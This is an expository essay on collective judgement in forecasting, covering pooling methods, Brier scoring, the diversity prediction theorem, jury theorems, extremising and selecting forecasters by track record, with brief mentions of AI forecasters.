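# Do Crowds Beat Experts? Pooled Human and AI Judgement and the Forecasting of AI Risks

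## How many people's judgements are collected, combined and scored

Collective judgement means asking many people the same question and combining their answers into one. In the best-known example, from 1907, the statistician Francis Galton examined visitors' guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock fair and found that the crowd's combined guess was very close. The journalist James Surowiecki gave the idea its popular name in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). Intelligence agencies have since used such methods to forecast conflicts, and companies have used them to find out whether their projects are running late. Researchers now also use them to study artificial intelligence, asking how fast it will advance, how likely a catastrophe is and which dangers its developers have overlooked. AI systems also produce forecasts, which can be used alone or combined with human ones.

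### Pooling and crowd search

An organiser can use a crowd in two ways. In pooling, also called aggregation, everyone estimates the same quantity and the organiser combines the estimates, usually by taking the mean or the median. In crowd search, each person looks for a solution or a flaw, and the organiser keeps only the best finds.

In 2001 and 2002, NASA pooled the judgements of amateurs by letting anyone on the internet mark what looked like craters on photographs of Mars. The amateurs' averaged coordinates were as accurate as expert scientists' classifications, according to *Harnessing Crowds* (Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas, 2009). InnoCentive searches a crowd for solutions by posting other firms' research problems online with a cash prize attached. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) followed 166 such problems from the laboratories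 of 26 firms, most of which had first tried to solve them in-house. On average, 240 people read each full problem statement and ten submitted a solution. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%. One firm could not explain a pathology that had turned up in a drug study, and leading toxicologists could not help. A protein crystallographer solved it within weeks, using methods common in her own field.

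Averaging her answer with the others would have destroyed it. Search can tolerate any number of bad attempts, as long as somebody can reliably recognise the good one. For 58% of the InnoCentive problems, the firms required experimental validation, such as a working compound or protocol, so a laboratory test could show whether a solution worked. Foldit, the protein-folding game, similarly computes a score for every shape a player makes. The other InnoCentive problems required only a written theoretical solution, which the firm had to judge by reading it. Without a reliable test, a bigger crowd mostly adds plausible wrong answers to sort through.

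People can pool their estimates without knowing whose is best, but their errors need to partly cancel. If three people put the length of a 100-metre bridge at 80, 95 and 125 metres, their mean is exactly right. If all three guess 30 metres too high because they have seen the same misleading photograph, the mean is also 30 metres too high, and adding a thousand more people with the same photograph will not improve it. Malone and colleagues name two common sources of shared error: early answers that influence later ones, and a group too uniform to include all the relevant points of view.

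Some schemes combine searching with pooling. The clothing company Threadless searches for T-shirt designs by inviting anyone to submit one, then pools the crowd's ratings of the entries. This works for T-shirts because the company wants to know what the crowd likes. When the crowd is judging a scientific claim or a suspected danger, a vote reintroduces the voters' shared errors.

### Ways of collecting judgement

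A survey is the simplest method. People answer alone, usually once, and the organiser takes the middle of their replies. For *ForecastBench*, a running test of AI forecasts against human ones, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 500 members of the public, gave each 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and used the median answer to each question. People who work alone can't copy one another's mistakes or learn from one another. If the survey is taken only once, its answers become outdated as news comes in.

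In a forecasting tournament, individuals or teams answer a long list of questions about real events, and the organisers rank them by accuracy. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held the most influential one from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups forecast hundreds of events, most of them with an outcome due within a year. One example, given in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and grouped them into teams, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A superforecaster is therefore a generalist with a proven record,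 whereas a domain expert works or does research in the field that the question is about. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by the project's own researchers, reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If luck alone had put them in the top 2%, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the second year.

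In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of answering a questionnaire. A contract might pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Malone and colleagues see this as an advantage over plain averaging, because well-informed people trade heavily and profit from correcting other people's biases. When Microsoft opened one of its first internal markets, on a project's completion date, the price fell within minutes to a 1% chance of finishing on time. Managers had believed the project was on schedule, but it finished three months late. Markets with few traders do less well. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb of the studies available in 2022, concluded that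 pooled forecasts generally beat the prediction markets of the time, which had low trading volumes and poor incentives.

Online forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities without any trading. Users enter a forecast, see the crowd's forecast and can revise their own at any time. The published Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes it as better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. A newcomer could therefore score fairly well by copying it. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions.

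Structured group discussion lets people exchange reasons, but in a fixed order meant to limit the influence of the most outspoken member. Typically each member estimates alone, the group talks, and each member then estimates again. In the experiment behind *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), a speaker asked an audience eight questions and gave them 20 seconds to answer each one privately. Small groups then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight, after which everybody answered all eight again alone. Researchers can compare the first and second private answers to measure what the discussion added. Discussion can spread good arguments or bad guesses, and it takes experiments to find out which happens more often.

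### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast states how likely a specific event is, such as a 70% chance that a named law passes by a named date. The question's wording must be precise enough for a third party to say later whether the event happened. Once the answer is known, the question has resolved and the forecasts can be scored.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would try to get better scores instead of stating what they thought. His score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores (0.6 −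 1)² = 0.16.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is 80%. Stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. Stating 60% or 100% gives 0.20.

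The Brier score has two versions, and confusing them doubles or halves a result. Brier added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both possibilities, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The IARPA tournament used that version. Most recent work, including ForecastBench, counts only one possibility, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Since squared probabilities mean little to most readers, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, now also publishes a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the score, expressed as a percentage. On that scale, always guessing 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 to an index of 70.6%, and warn that this does not mean 70.6% of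 answers were right.

Forecasters can also be judged separately on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. In a shorter run of ten forecasts that Brier also printed, it rained three times. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not have shown when rain was more likely. On the modern scale, that person would have scored 0.21, worse than the 0.095 for the actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones.

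### Why one forecast proves little

An 80% forecast allows for failure one time in five, so a single outcome neither confirms nor refutes it. If each event in a series has a true chance of 80%, an overconfident forecaster who always says 99% will score better than one who says 80% on about four questions in five. But the penalty on the fifth is so large that the overconfident forecaster's average score is about 0.196, against 0.16 for the other (lower is better). It takes many questions to reveal this difference, and they must be reasonably independent, because ten questions that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence than one.

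To be compared fairly, forecasters must also answer the same questions, because some questions are far easier than others. A person who forecasts only whether stable governments will fall this week can say 2% every time and get nearly perfect scores. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a forecaster's mean Brier score depends on which events the forecaster chose. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters scored 0.096 overall and that of the public 0.121, a gap of 0.025. The superforecasters scored 0.118 on questions built from statistical series and 0.074 on questions taken from markets and platforms, a larger gap of 0.044. (Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since market questions that were still open were scored against the crowd's latest estimate instead of an outcome.) Comparing superforecasters on the first kind of question with the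 public on the second, where the public scored 0.089, would have made the public look like the better forecasters.

A forecaster's score depends on how hard the questions were and when the forecasts were made, since an election is easier to forecast the day before than six months ahead. Metaculus accounts for both by averaging each person's score over the life of a question and comparing it with everyone else's on that question. ForecastBench adjusts statistically for difficulty so that it can rank forecasters who answered different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that such a ranking is partly extrapolation, because the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and newer AI systems have answered different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has a stake in the matter, but the objection is sound because the adjustment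 relies on an estimate of how hard each question was, and errors in that estimate carry over into the ranking.

### Average expert, best expert, pool of experts

The claim that a crowd "beat the experts" can mean three things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The average expert is the easiest benchmark for a crowd to beat. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the error of a group's mean can never exceed the average error of its members, so a panel of experts always does at least as well as its own average member. A crowd of laypeople has no such guarantee against an average expert, but it does have an advantage, because pooling removes much of the random error that a single expert's judgement still contains.

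Whether a crowd beats the best expert depends on whether that expert is chosen before or after the results are known. In any large group, someone will turn out to have been closer than the crowd, often by luck, but identifying that person afterwards is no use. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) therefore compare the crowd with a randomly drawn member, where the draw may favour people with better records. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable to picking one person, unless the best member can be identified with certainty. This comparison measures only relative accuracy, however. When they re-analysed a sports betting experiment in which the participants shared a bias, the crowd still did better than its individual members but was not particularly accurate.

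A fair test compares a crowd with a pool of experts on the same questions and combines each group's forecasts equally well. Such tests are rare, and technicalities and colleagues found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. technicalities and colleagues also show that the result can depend heavily on how forecasts are combined. The average forecast from the Good Judgment Project's volunteers did notably worse than US intelligence analysts, but the project's most accurate pooling method did better than the analysts.

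Three views about who makes the most accurate judgements underlie these comparisons. The first favours large crowds. *Wisdom of Crowds cluster ensemble* (2016) summarises Surowiecki's thesis that many diverse people deciding independently can do better on some questions than individuals or even experts. The second is that who is in the pool matters more than how many, so the judging should be left to forecasters with a proven record or people who know the field. The third and newest view favours AI forecasters, working alone or with people. These include language models that can search for evidence and revise a probability as they go, surveyed in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

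## The case for large crowds

Supporters of large crowds think it is better to ask many people and combine their answers than to look for one expert. The evidence they cite most often is still Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), which used the cards from a competition in Plymouth where visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox's dressed carcass. Galton ranked the 787 legible guesses and took the middle one, 1,207 lb, which was 0.8% above the actual weight of 1,198 lb. He called this result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment than might have been expected".

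Galton's crowd did even better than he reported. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found copying errors in the worksheets. The median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean was 1,197 lb, which was exactly the true weight. Galton preferred the median because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. As *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* points out, the popular version of the story, in which the mean does best, is Surowiecki's.

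Surowiecki argues in *The Wisdom of Crowds* that "chasing the expert is a mistake, and a costly one at that". In his account, every guess contains some information and some error, and averaging removes most of the error. For this to work, people must hold diverse opinions, form them independently and draw on their own knowledge, and there must be a way to combine their answers. When a finance professor asked 56 students to guess the number of beans in a jar of 850, the group's estimate was 871, and only one student came closer. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, studio audiences picked the right answer 91% of the time, compared with almost 65% for the friends contestants phoned, though Surowiecki admits that the two groups did not always face the same questions.

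He also concedes that a few people usually beat the group, but says they are different people each time. That is plausible for guessing jelly beans, which involves little skill, but the superforecasters' consistent records suggest it is not true of forecasting world events.

Galton's crowd may also have been more expert than it sounds. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a reply published the same year, Perry-Coste (1907) suspected that the great majority of entrants at such shows were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated carcass weights for a living. Surowiecki's most impressive story also involves experts. In 1968 the naval officer John Craven asked a group of mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage experts to bet on what had happened to the lost submarine *Scorpion*, and combined their bets into a location 220 yards from the wreck. Both cases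 are good evidence for pooling judgements, but weaker evidence for pooling the judgements of laypeople.

### Why the mean beats the average member

The political scientist Scott Page supplied the mathematics behind Surowiecki's rule, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference* (2007). The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Page measures diversity by this variance, which is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean.

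The proof is short. Let T be the true value, g one person's guess and m the mean of all the guesses. The person's error is the distance from the guess to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

g − T = (g − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(g − T)² = (g − m)² + 2(g − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over everybody. The middle term vanishes, because the guesses above the mean exactly balance those below it. That leaves

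average of (g − T)² = variance + (m − T)²

and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem. Suppose four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140 when the true value is 100. Their mean is 105.

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the mean (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 1,225 |
| 90 | 100 | 225 |
| 120 | 400 | 225 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 1,225 |
| Average | 750 | 725 |

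The crowd misses by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is 750 − 725. In Galton's competition, the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so their variance was about 3,830. Because the mean was exactly right, the average squared error of the individual guesses was also about 3,830, while the crowd's squared error was zero.

A crowd never does worse than its average member, because a variance can't be negative. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that this guarantee extends to any strictly convex measure of error, roughly one that penalises each further step from the truth more than the last. The Brier score is a squared error, so the mean of several forecasters' probabilities always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

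The theorem does not show that the crowd beats its best member. It did in the example, where the best guess, 90, had a squared error of 100. But if the true value had been 90, the second person would have been exactly right and the crowd would have missed by 15. In Page's own example, seven analysts predicted the first dozen picks of American football's 2005 draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so the crowd's squared error was 34.4, well below the best analyst's 75. Page adds that a crowd won't always do better than its best member.

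His conclusion from the theorem that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability" is less well supported. Romaniega (2023) objects that the two play asymmetric roles, as a small change to the example shows. If the guess of 140 is replaced with 180, the variance more than doubles, from 725 to 1,725, but the average individual error rises by more, from 750 to 1,950, so the crowd's squared error increases from 25 to 225. An organiser can't add diversity while holding everything else fixed, so a new member with an unusual view helps only if that view is accurate enough.

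### Diversity in problem solving

Page makes a bolder claim about people who solve problems together. In a computer model, he compared teams of the best individual problem solvers with teams drawn at random, and the random teams almost always did better. The best solvers tended to think alike, so they got stuck in the same places. With the economist Lu Hong, he then proved that "diversity trumps ability" under four conditions. The problem must be too hard for any one person to solve every time, and everyone must have some relevant skill. For every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool must be able to find an improvement. Finally, the teams must be fairly large and come from a large pool. In this theorem, team members search for a solution by building on one another's finds; they don't average their answers.

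In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) uses these results to defend democracy. She treats debate as joint problem solving and voting as a way of pooling judgements, and argues that including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that leads the others to the right verdict, which no juror could have reached alone. She accepts that a majority vote amplifies any prejudice the voters share, but thinks it unlikely that people in a free society would be both badly informed and uniform in their thinking.

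Hong and Page's theorem depends heavily on the condition that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, which comes close to assuming that the crowd will succeed. A jury is also an awkward example, because it chooses between only two options, guilty and not guilty, and *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* proves that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold in that case. Romaniega derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, from assumptions meant to be more realistic. The sensible reading of Hong and Page is that a team of clones wastes its extra members. Their theorem gives no reason to prefer a random team for a problem that most people lack the skills to attempt.

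### Condorcet's jury theorem

When a group chooses between two options by majority vote, supporters of crowds can appeal to an older result, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its two assumptions, that voters are competent and that they are independent. In the simplest version, each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows.

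Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a majority of 101 voters that is right about 2% of the time.

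Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". For example, jurors might all hear the same witness, whose testimony points to the right verdict 90% of the time. If each juror has a 60% chance of voting as the testimony suggests, a jury of thousands will almost certainly follow the witness. It will therefore be right about 90% of the time, and adding jurors can't raise its accuracy above that. One could restore independence by taking the testimony as given and looking only at how each juror interprets it. But then the jurors are no longer competent in every case, because whenever the witness is wrong, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that most such theorems face this tension between independence and competence. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but accept the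 more modest one that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

### Pooling probabilities

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of votes, and an organiser can combine these in several ways. For three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the mean and the median are both 70%. The organiser can also average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The three forecasts have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and log-odds of 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386. The average of the log-odds is 0.880, which converts back to odds of 2.41, or a probability of 70.7%.

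The rules diverge when one forecaster is nearly certain. If the third forecast is 99% instead of 80%, the median stays at 70% and the mean rises to 76%, but the average of log-odds gives 87.5%, because the step from 80% to 99% is large on the log-odds scale. Giving that forecast more influence is useful if the forecaster knows something and harmful if they are just overconfident. The log-odds method also fails if any forecast is 0% or 100%. The median is the safest choice against careless answers, but it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle. For very unlikely events, the choice of rule can change the pooled figure severalfold, which matters for estimates of an AI catastrophe.

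Whichever rule they use, organisers often extremise the result. They multiply its log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. A factor of 2 squares the odds.

| Pooling rule | Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% | Extremised by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 84.5% |
| Median | 70% | 84.5% |
| Average of log-odds | 70.7% | 85.3% |

A pooled forecast can justifiably be more confident than any of the individual forecasts, because each forecaster may know something the others do not. Suppose all three forecasters began at 50% and then each found a separate piece of evidence. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, someone who had seen all three pieces should multiply the odds (1.5 × 2.33 × 4 = 14), which gives a probability of 93%. If all three had instead read the same report and interpreted it a little differently, they would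 have no separate evidence to combine, and about 70% would be right. With three forecasters, multiplying the average log-odds by 1 corresponds to fully shared evidence and multiplying by 3 to fully separate evidence. Real groups fall somewhere in between, so a factor of 2 is a compromise. A team whose members have already exchanged what they know needs a smaller factor. In practice, organisers can choose the factor that would have worked best on resolved questions.

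The calculation depends on where the forecasters started. Suppose everyone knows that such events happen 10% of the time, and three people each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Someone with all the evidence should estimate about 86%. Extremising would instead push the pooled 30% down towards zero, because it moves forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the base rate. So an extremising factor tuned on one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another, especially where events are rare.

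There is a different reason to extremise AI forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models hedge towards 50%, often giving something like 60% where 85% would be right. Extremising corrects this hedging whether or not the forecasters have the same information. The paper also reports that a plain mean of repeated AI forecasts was hard to beat. A language model asked to read and weigh the forecasts did worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers.

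### Finding the answer that most people miss

Averaging cannot correct a mistake that most of a crowd shares. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way round this that does not require knowing who the experts are. They ask each person to answer the question and to predict what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

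One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 people in 100 say yes and expect 80% of others to agree with them. The other 35 say no, but they know how tempting the mistake is and expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then that 76.5% will say yes and 23.5% will say no. Since 35% say no, more than predicted, the correct answer is "surprisingly popular". The method works because people who know about Harrisburg can also guess what everyone else will think, whereas people who have never heard of it have no reason to expect disagreement.

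Prelec and his co-authors tested the method on state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant, and guesses at the prices of artworks. Across the studies, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's stated confidence. Yang and Sandberg (2023) suggest in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* that it can also reveal views that social norms suppress, such as an expectation in 2016 that Donald Trump would win. The method still needs a minority who have the right answer and realise that they are a minority. People who are confidently wrong and know that others disagree with them can look much like a group of experts.

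### Does talking spoil a crowd?

Surowiecki wanted people to think as independently as possible, and a simulation by Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, supports this. Their artificial forecasters each looked at a few features of a situation, predicted a good or bad outcome, and then voted. In some runs they could copy the method of a more successful forecaster, which made the majority vote less accurate. The most accurate crowds had members who learned alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong. Those crowds also had the least accurate members, because they had spread out to cover features that others ignored.

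For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as Switzerland's population density, and had them answer each one five times. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds and others did not. Those who saw the answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

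Page's theorem explains how this can happen. If the four people who guessed 70, 90, 120 and 140 all move halfway towards their mean of 105, the average individual squared error falls from 750 to about 206. But the variance of the guesses falls by the same amount, so the crowd's squared error is still 25. Anyone who looks only at how closely the guesses agree will trust them more than before, even though the crowd's estimate is no more accurate.

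Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, replied that the outcome depends on who listens to whom. They recruited more than 1,000 people online and placed some of them in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. Participants made an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates and then revised their own. In these networks the guesses converged, as they had in Zurich, but the crowd's mean also moved closer to the truth, because people with better first guesses tended to revise them less. In the example, if the person who guessed 90 keeps that guess while the other three move halfway to the mean, the crowd's estimate improves from 105 to about 103. In networks where everyone could see one central person's guess, the crowd moved towards that guess, and its error was more likely to grow.

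The two experiments are compatible. In both, seeing other people's answers reduces diversity, and the crowd improves only if better-informed people have more influence on the result. They are more likely to have that influence on questions where people can tell how much they know. In their review of this literature, Yang and Sandberg describe the effect of social influence as under debate, but they conclude that a crowd usually does badly when most people in it blindly follow others.

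People who talk can also exchange reasons, which the participants in these two experiments could not do. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* reports an experiment in which a live audience answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups of five gave a better estimate than averaging the private first guesses of all 5,180 people. The groups talked separately, so a bad argument in one did not spread to the others.

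## The case for selected forecasters and experts

The idea of relying on a few good judges instead of a large crowd is old. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) cites Plato's Socrates as an early supporter, who suggested that "a good decision is based on knowledge and not on numbers". The economist Robin Hanson, who belonged to one of the teams in the IARPA tournament, is a modern supporter. His team had thousands of participants, but he wrote in *Wanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that most of the value came from a few dozen of them. He added that these might not be the people anyone would have picked from their CVs.

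Supporters of this view argue that averaging removes only the errors people don't share, and that a handful of people is enough to remove most of those.

### How shared errors limit a crowd

Suppose n people answer many questions, and each person's errors average to zero across them. Each person's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error on every question.

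The error of the group's mean is the sum of the individual errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so

variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If forecasters' errors are independent, the variance of the crowd's average forecast is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If the errors are correlated, the variance is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the second term shrinks, so adding people cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

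A crowd of n people whose errors have a correlation of ρ does as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. For 100 people with an error correlation of 0.3, that is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, and adding another 900 people hardly changes it.

| People in the crowd | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 | Worth, if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
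| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed in this way that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The formula also favours crowds, because it leaves out any bias that is the same on every question.

Even when people share little error, most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. Jack Soll asks his students at Duke University how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle, and the answer is $69. A single guess misses by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35 and the mean of three by $30. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, going from one person to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50.

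Choosing better people, by contrast, lowers σ² itself. Suppose the errors of a crowd's typical members have a standard deviation of 10, those of its five best members have a standard deviation of 7, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The mean of 100 typical members then has a typical error of 5.5, and the mean of the five best has 4.6. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be only 1.0 for the 100 and 3.1 for the five. The case for selection therefore depends on how strongly people's errors are correlated.

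The advantage of selected judges also depends on their not being too alike. If the five best have all learned from the same sources and their correlation is 0.6, their typical error rises to 5.8 and they do worse than the group of 100. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found this problem among AI forecasters, whose predictions are often so highly correlated that a less typical model can add the most to the pool. AI could also make people's judgements more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI advice as a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult the same source.

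When a group votes, a bigger crowd can be less accurate than a smaller one. Suppose half the questions are easy, and each voter gets 80% of them right, while the other half are misleading, and each voter gets only 40% right. One person gets 60% of the answers right overall. A majority of five gets 94% of the easy questions and 32% of the misleading ones, or 63% overall. A majority of 101 gets nearly all the easy ones but only about 2% of the misleading ones, or 51% overall. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, used simulations and mathematical analysis and found that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate across a realistic range of difficulty. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), an account of this research, puts the best size at around five to seven.

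### Choosing judges by their record

The simplest way to select forecasters is to find the best one and ignore everyone else. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn as the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. In the next six months, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

Mannes and colleagues propose ranking judges by past accuracy and averaging the estimates of the top few, typically three to six. An organiser then has to identify only a group of better judges rather than the single best one, and the group's errors can still partly cancel. The researchers tested this method on about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices from laboratory studies, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists. The table gives the reduction in error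 compared with the average member of each panel. The figures for small crowds are averages across crowd sizes from two to ten.

| Whose estimate to use | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person on the latest result | 12% | 15% |
| Best person on the record so far | 25% | 10% |
| Mean of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Small crowd chosen on the latest result | 34% | 26% |
| Small crowd chosen on the record so far | 42% | 24% |

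Small crowds clearly beat the single best person, and beat the whole panel by a smaller margin. Among economists, the three who had been most accurate last time were enough to beat everyone's mean. In the laboratory data, beating everyone's mean took about seven people chosen on their record so far, and no small crowd chosen on only one result did so.

People who choose their own judges tend to pick too few. In another experiment by the same researchers, 80 students earned money by choosing which of 11 economists to follow over 24 rounds. Only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time.

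Selection also works on a much larger scale. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) studied fantasy football, in which people pick imaginary teams and score points when their players do well in real matches. Among roughly 2.5 million participants, experience and past rankings explained 23% of the variation in the next season's scores. Much of the rest was presumably luck, but smaller crowds of people with high predicted scores still chose better than the whole crowd.

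A forecaster's record is even more informative in forecasting tournaments. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season of the Good Judgment Project and the next. They scaled accuracy by how many questions a person answered, so some of this correlation may reflect steady participation. Keeping only the forecasters with the best previous records also improved the pooled forecast. But past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of any single forecast, so a good record is a much better guide to someone's accuracy over many questions than on one.

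### Weighting people by what they add

An organiser can also keep more of the crowd and give some members more weight. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue for weighting people by their contribution to the crowd rather than by their own past scores. They calculate the crowd's score on past questions with and without each person, and the average difference is that person's contribution. People who made the crowd worse get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their contributions.

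Suppose three people give an event chances of 30%, 30% and 60%, and it happens. Their mean is 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. Without the third person, the mean is 30% and the score is 0.49, so that person improved the crowd's score by 0.13. If all three had said 95%, each would have had an excellent score, but removing any one of them would not have changed the crowd's score. The measure therefore rewards people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong.

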